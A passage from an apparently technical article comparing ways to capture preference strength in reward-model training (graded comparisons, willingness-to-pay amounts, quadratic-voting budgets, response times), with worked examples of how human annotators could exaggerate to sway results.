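| Penalty | Formula | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
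| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The margin version, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models, keeps the penalty high until the chosen response leads by more than m. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled version, which has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset m times.

The two versions can give different responses the higher reward. Suppose the six A supporters in the running example answer "slightly better" and the four B supporters answer "much better". With the margin penalty, the six push for A with a total force of 4.4 and the four push for B with 3.8, so A gets the higher reward although everyone answered honestly. No label can exert a force greater than 1 under this penalty, which leaves little room for strong preferences to outweigh a larger number of weak ones. With the scaled penalty, the totals are 3 for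 A and 6 for B, so B wins. A designer who collects grades to protect minorities with strong preferences therefore has to choose the penalty with that in mind.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the three penalties by training reward models on 6,766 pairs and testing them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. The ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. Starting from a model already trained on ratings of single responses raised the scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The gain almost vanished when the researchers trained language models on the same pairs with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points.

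A second dataset gave a similar result. Kaufmann and colleagues used "slight" or "clear" preference labels from MultiPref, a collection of judgments by 227 crowdworkers, and gained 0.6 points on a later version of RewardBench, which could easily be chance. Neither test is ideal for judging the value of preference strength, because both benchmarks mainly measure whether a reward model gets the direction of a preference right. The reason to collect strength is to settle cases where improving one answer makes another worse.

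Grades are also noisy. The HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement on direction and strength was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators who had called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 repeat comparisons, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, using the grade to select reliable labels rather than to measure welfare.

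Annotators' answers don't justify counting "much better" as exactly three times "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues criticize such hand-picked weights and instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. In their model, the annotator's impression of a pair is the difference in reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the grade whose interval contains that impression. Suppose the boundaries are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's reward is higher by 1. The annotator calls A much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, and about equal 20%, and favors B the remaining 18%. Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries together until the predicted grades match the annotators' grades. On new data, the method predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

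If all annotators use "much better" too freely, the fitted boundary for that grade moves down, which corrects some of the exaggeration. But the method fits one set of boundaries for everyone, so it can't correct for a group that exaggerates while others don't.

The top grade limits exaggeration by capping the preference strength an annotator can claim, but the six A supporters can still win by all choosing it, as with the two-grade scale considered earlier.

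HelpSteer2 also used a filter that makes it hard for one annotator to sway the result by exaggerating. It collected three to five grades for most pairs, kept the three most similar and averaged those. It then dropped pairs where even these three differed by more than two points, and pairs where the average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878. An annotator whose grade is far from everyone else's has no influence, but neither does a sincere minority. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better. The average of all five grades favors B, but the filter keeps the three matching grades and records A as slightly better, discarding the two annotators' strong preference for B.

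### Stated willingness to pay

Unlike grades, amounts of money have no ceiling and increase in even steps, so $5 is five times $1 whoever names it. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that binary comparisons can't always identify the model a developer prefers, therefore asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. Five labelers gave over 25,000 such judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer.

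The amounts look sensible in individual cases. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to a full explanation of common data structures when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair of accurate descriptions of the nuclear family that differed mostly in formality and detail received 0.13.

If w is the stated value of moving from response y to response y′, training minimizes the sum of

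(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

When several people judge the same pair, this sum is smallest when the difference in reward equals the mean of the amounts they report. This method uses strength more directly than any other in this section. If the ten annotators report amounts equal to their utilities, the fitted reward of B exceeds that of A by 0.30, which is the difference in average welfare.

**Three experiments.** The first test was small enough for labelers to judge whole models. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the responses to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on the binary choices did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Training on amounts was right in 44 of these and training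 on choices in 16. (The numbers add up to more than 48 because either answer counts as right when the labeler has no overall preference.)

In the second experiment, the simulation described earlier, training on strength led to a 50% higher mean reward. After 2,000 training steps, the model trained on strength was ahead of where the other model was after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude from these error-free simulated labels that cardinal feedback would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as much of it.

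For the third experiment, they trained a chatbot on the real amounts and another on the real choices.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs with differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
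| Only pairs with differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as expected if the amounts redirect training toward important differences. But both models were close to chance on new pairs, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from a very low level.

The labelers paid nothing, so they could exaggerate by naming any amount. In the ten-annotator example, a single A supporter could make A win by stating 3.2 instead of 0.1. Whitfill and Slocum say that collecting the money would be ideal. One of the studies they cite in support of the method is a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Real payments would create another problem, because a rich annotator may pay more than a poor one for the same improvement.

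The dataset's only restraint on exaggeration is that the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This cancels uniform exaggeration, since someone who multiplies every amount by ten gets the same rescaled numbers. It also means that exaggerating one pair reduces the weight of the others. Suppose an annotator values the better response at $1 in each of 100 pairs, half of them favoring the response shown first, and then claims $10 for one pair. After rescaling, that pair counts for 7.1 instead of 1, but each of the other 99 counts for only 0.71. An annotator who cares equally about every pair would lose by this, but one who only wants to win a single pair would have little reason to hold back.

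Rescaling removes real differences in stakes along with false ones. If the four B supporters have more to lose than the others on every prompt, dividing by the standard deviation hides that difference.

### Budgets across many decisions

A procedure can deliberately impose the tradeoff that rescaling creates by accident. If annotators have a limited amount of influence to divide among many comparisons, claiming a strong preference in one leaves them less for the rest.

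Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that this idea can, in theory, remove almost all of the loss without payments. Their procedure links many similar decisions and requires each person to give each possible report as often as the known distribution of preferences predicts. If half of all preferences are strong, an annotator who judges 1,000 pairs must mark exactly 500 as strong. Marking a weak preference as strong then means marking a strong one as weak, which is a bad trade. According to Drexl and Kleiner's *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making* (2014), the result assumes that the decisions are independent copies of the same problem, that the designer knows the true distribution, and that everyone's beliefs about the others match it. When decisions come one after another, people must also be extremely patient.

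**Storable votes**, a simpler scheme by the economist Alessandra Casella, give each person one vote per decision and let them save votes for later. They would solve the earlier example of three annotators and three prompts, in which majority voting selected B every time although all three annotators would have been better off with A. Suppose each annotator has three votes to divide freely among the prompts and puts all of them on the one they care about most. A then wins every prompt by 3 to 0, and each annotator gets a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.2. An annotator who wanted B on another prompt would need all three votes just to force a tie there, and would risk losing the prompt that matters most to them.

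Selling votes at a fixed price still encourages people to spend everything they have on one decision, so their votes show which preference is strongest but not how much stronger it is than the others.

Under **quadratic voting**, x votes cost x². *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who casts 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third, at a cost of 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. The square makes the number of votes proportional to preference strength. Suppose a vote has probability p of changing the result, and the result is worth u to the voter. After x votes, one more is worth p·u and costs about 2x, so the voter stops when these are equal, at x = p·u/2. Someone who cares nine times as much buys nine times as many votes. With a constant price, the voter would buy either no votes or as many as possible. Lalley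 and Weyl proved that if everyone agrees on p, only a quadratic price leads to the decision with the highest total utility.

A designer can keep wealth out of the result by replacing money with a fixed number of credits to divide among several decisions. Suppose the ten annotators also compare responses C and D to another prompt. The six who slightly prefer A prefer C by 0.9, and the four who strongly prefer B prefer D by 0.1. Each annotator has 82 credits, enough for nine votes on one comparison (81 credits) and one vote on the other (1 credit).

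| Votes cast | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes in proportion to strength | 6 | 36 | 54 | 4 |
| Each of the six buys 7 votes for A and 5 for C | 42 | 36 | 30 | 4 |

In the first row, the votes match the total utilities, so B and C win. This result has the highest average welfare, whereas simple majority votes would have selected A and C. In the second row, the six exaggerate to make A win, which requires giving up 24 of their 54 votes for C.

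They can safely do this here because C was never in danger. If another group had put 40 votes behind D, doing this would have turned C's lead of 54 to 44 into a defeat by 30 to 44, and each of the six would have lost 0.9 to gain 0.1. Budgets therefore discourage exaggeration only if annotators think a vote is about equally likely to be decisive in every comparison. A contractor who never sees the totals may well think so, but an organized group of users might know which comparisons are safe.

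Groups can also save credits by spreading their votes across each other's comparisons, which Georgescu and colleagues consider the most serious weakness of quadratic voting. Suppose two annotators each have 81 credits, and each would spend them all on nine votes in a different comparison. If each instead buys six votes in both comparisons, they spend only 72 credits each, and each comparison gets 12 votes instead of nine. One person with several accounts can do the same. Georgescu and colleagues also show that when several options compete in one election, a voter may gain by giving more votes to a rival option than to their true favorite.

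Credits measure how an annotator's preferences compare with one another, not how much the annotator has at stake overall. If A versus B were the only comparison, everyone would spend all their credits on it, and the result would be the 6 to 4 majority again. Dividing an annotator's willingness to pay by its standard deviation has almost the same effect as a quadratic budget, because it also fixes the sum of the squared amounts if the amounts for and against the first response roughly balance out.

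**Limits for repeated decisions.** No budget scheme is strategyproof. Drexl and Kleiner cite Hortala-Vallve's proof that even for a whole set of decisions, the only strategyproof rules are voting rules that ignore preference strength. They then ask whether a slightly weaker standard allows other rules. In their model, two people repeatedly accept or reject proposals, and honesty must be the best choice even for someone who knows the other person's current preference but not their future preferences.

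Rules that use preference strength can meet this standard. For example, a proposal might pass if at least one of the two people supports it, unless the other uses one of a limited number of vetoes. People would then save their vetoes for proposals they strongly oppose. But using up a veto is a loss, just as paying a charge is, and this loss can cancel out the benefit of better decisions. Drexl and Kleiner prove that for many distributions of preferences, a simple vote on every proposal gives higher expected welfare than any rule of this kind that always respects unanimous agreement. If support and opposition are equally likely at every strength, the simple vote also beats every rule that doesn't involve chance. The number of decisions and the two people's patience make no difference.

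Jackson and Sonnenschein's result differs from Drexl and Kleiner's because it uses a different standard of honesty. Their near-perfect result requires people to be uncertain about one another in exactly the way the designer expects. Drexl and Kleiner's proof covers only two people, and they call larger groups a major open problem, so the proof doesn't rule out gains for a project with hundreds of annotators. The evidence for such gains is also theoretical. An annotator with no interest in the outcome has no reason to save credits for the comparisons that matter.

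### Response times

Unlike the methods described so far, recording how long each forced choice takes requires no additional judgment from annotators. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close, so a designer could use these times to learn about preference strength.

**The drift-diffusion model.** Psychologists explain the link between speed and strength with a model of how evidence builds up during a decision:

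1. The annotator spends some time reading the responses, which the model treats separately from deciding.
2. Evidence starts at zero. It drifts toward A or B at an average rate v, equal to the difference in utility, with random noise along the way.
3. The annotator chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, or B when it reaches −a. A cautious annotator has a high barrier.
4. The decision time is the time the evidence takes to reach a barrier.

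The model implies the Bradley–Terry formula, with a sensitivity β of 2a. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore 2av, which mixes strength with caution. It also implies that

v/a = (win rate of A − win rate of B) / mean decision time.

Multiplying this ratio by the log-odds gives 2v², so caution cancels out and strength is the square root of half the product. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) also note in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that choices and times together determine both strength and caution. The table applies this calculation to the ten annotators, first with equal caution and then with careful A supporters and hurried B supporters. In the second case, using log-odds alone selected the wrong response. Times are in the model's own units.

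| | Win rate of preferred response | Log-odds | Mean decision time | v/a | Recovered strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six A supporters (a = 2.5) | 62% | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Four B supporters (a = 2.5) | 98.9% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Six careful A supporters (a = 10) | 88% | 2.0 | 76 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Four hurried B supporters (a = 1) | 86% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

In principle, timing annotators' responses can distinguish a careful annotator from one with strong preferences. But the calculation assumes that the noise is equally large for everyone. If one annotator thinks twice as fast as another, the formula makes their preferences look about 1.4 times as strong.

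Response times also help where choices are least informative. With a barrier of 1, someone with a preference of strength 3 chooses the better response 99.75% of the time, and someone with a preference of strength 6 almost always does. A hundred choices would rarely be enough to tell the two apart, but the second person takes half as long to choose, on average.

**Tests on single decision makers.** *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the ratio v/a to find a person's favorite option in limited questioning time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. Using response times along with choices consistently led to fewer wrong final recommendations than using choices alone. The advantage came mainly from strong preferences,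 and the method worked about as well without subtracting reading time. The formula that also uses log-odds, as in the last column of the table, performed less consistently. Because the simulated people obeyed the model exactly, the test doesn't measure how well the method works for people who don't. The researchers warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where attention varies.

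Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real choices and response times from a hundred people, each of whom had made about 141 choices between a smaller amount of money now and ten dollars later. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. Including response times lowered the error rate from 7.5% to 6.3%, a reduction of about a sixth. It also made nearly 90% of the participants appear more patient in the estimates. These are modest gains under good conditions, with short questions of the same form and enough answers to fit a model to each person.

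In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) adapt the ratio to neural networks and to datasets in which each pair appears only once. Their method must first estimate the average time people would take on each pair. In a simple fit, any error in that estimate would carry over to the rewards, so they add a correction to the training penalty that leaves small errors with almost no effect. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they show that the ordinary method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while theirs grows only polynomially. The corrected method also estimated rewards more accurately on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the times. Their model assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which the ten annotators do not.

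Kaufmann and colleagues rely on much weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times among similar comparisons:

1. Group comparisons whose times are likely to be comparable, such as those by the same annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model so that the chosen response always has the higher reward and faster choices have larger differences in reward.

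With simulated annotators, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same performance. On MultiPref, with real annotators and language model responses, ranking by response time performed poorly, even though the researchers also grouped the comparisons by text length. They suspect that response times reflected too much besides preference strength, because MultiPref's annotators also had to grade strength, rate several qualities and write justifications.

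The method did work on MultiPref when it ranked comparisons by how well four annotators agreed. It improved the RewardBench score by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement doesn't show how strongly a minority feels. The ten annotators split 6 to 4, so their comparison would count as a weak preference.

Response times, like choice frequencies, can make a spelling error look as important as dangerous medical advice, because people make easy choices quickly even when little is at stake. Bored annotators who click without reading also answer quickly.

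An annotator who knows that speed counts can answer fast on purpose. In the first case in the table, adding up the ratios v/a gives 0.24 for A and 1.44 for B, so B wins. If the six A supporters always choose A and answer as fast as the B supporters, in 2.7 units of time, the total for A rises to 2.2 and A wins. Someone who rushes through a long text may pick the wrong response, but an annotator who wants to promote a political position can often tell at a glance which response supports it.

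ResponseRank can rank response times within each annotator's own answers, which removes any benefit from answering everything quickly. Annotators can still rush the comparisons they want to win and take longer on the others. Secrecy protects this method better than the others because annotators can't tell from the form that they are being timed, but that protection lasts only until people learn how the developer uses the times.

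### The four methods compared

| Method | Information gained | Cost | Openness to exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded comparisons | A few levels of strength, with uncertain steps between them | A slightly harder question, with low agreement on grades | Easy, but the top grade limits the effect |
| Stated willingness to pay | Amounts that developers can add up across prompts | About 6–10% more time per judgment | Easy and unlimited, unless rescaling makes one large claim reduce the others |
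| Budgets across decisions | How one annotator's preferences compare with one another | Planning by annotators and a record of everyone's spending | Costly for individuals who don't know which comparisons are close, but open to groups |
| Response times | A noisy sign of how easy each choice was | Almost nothing to record, but difficult to interpret for long texts | Easy for anyone who knows that speed counts |
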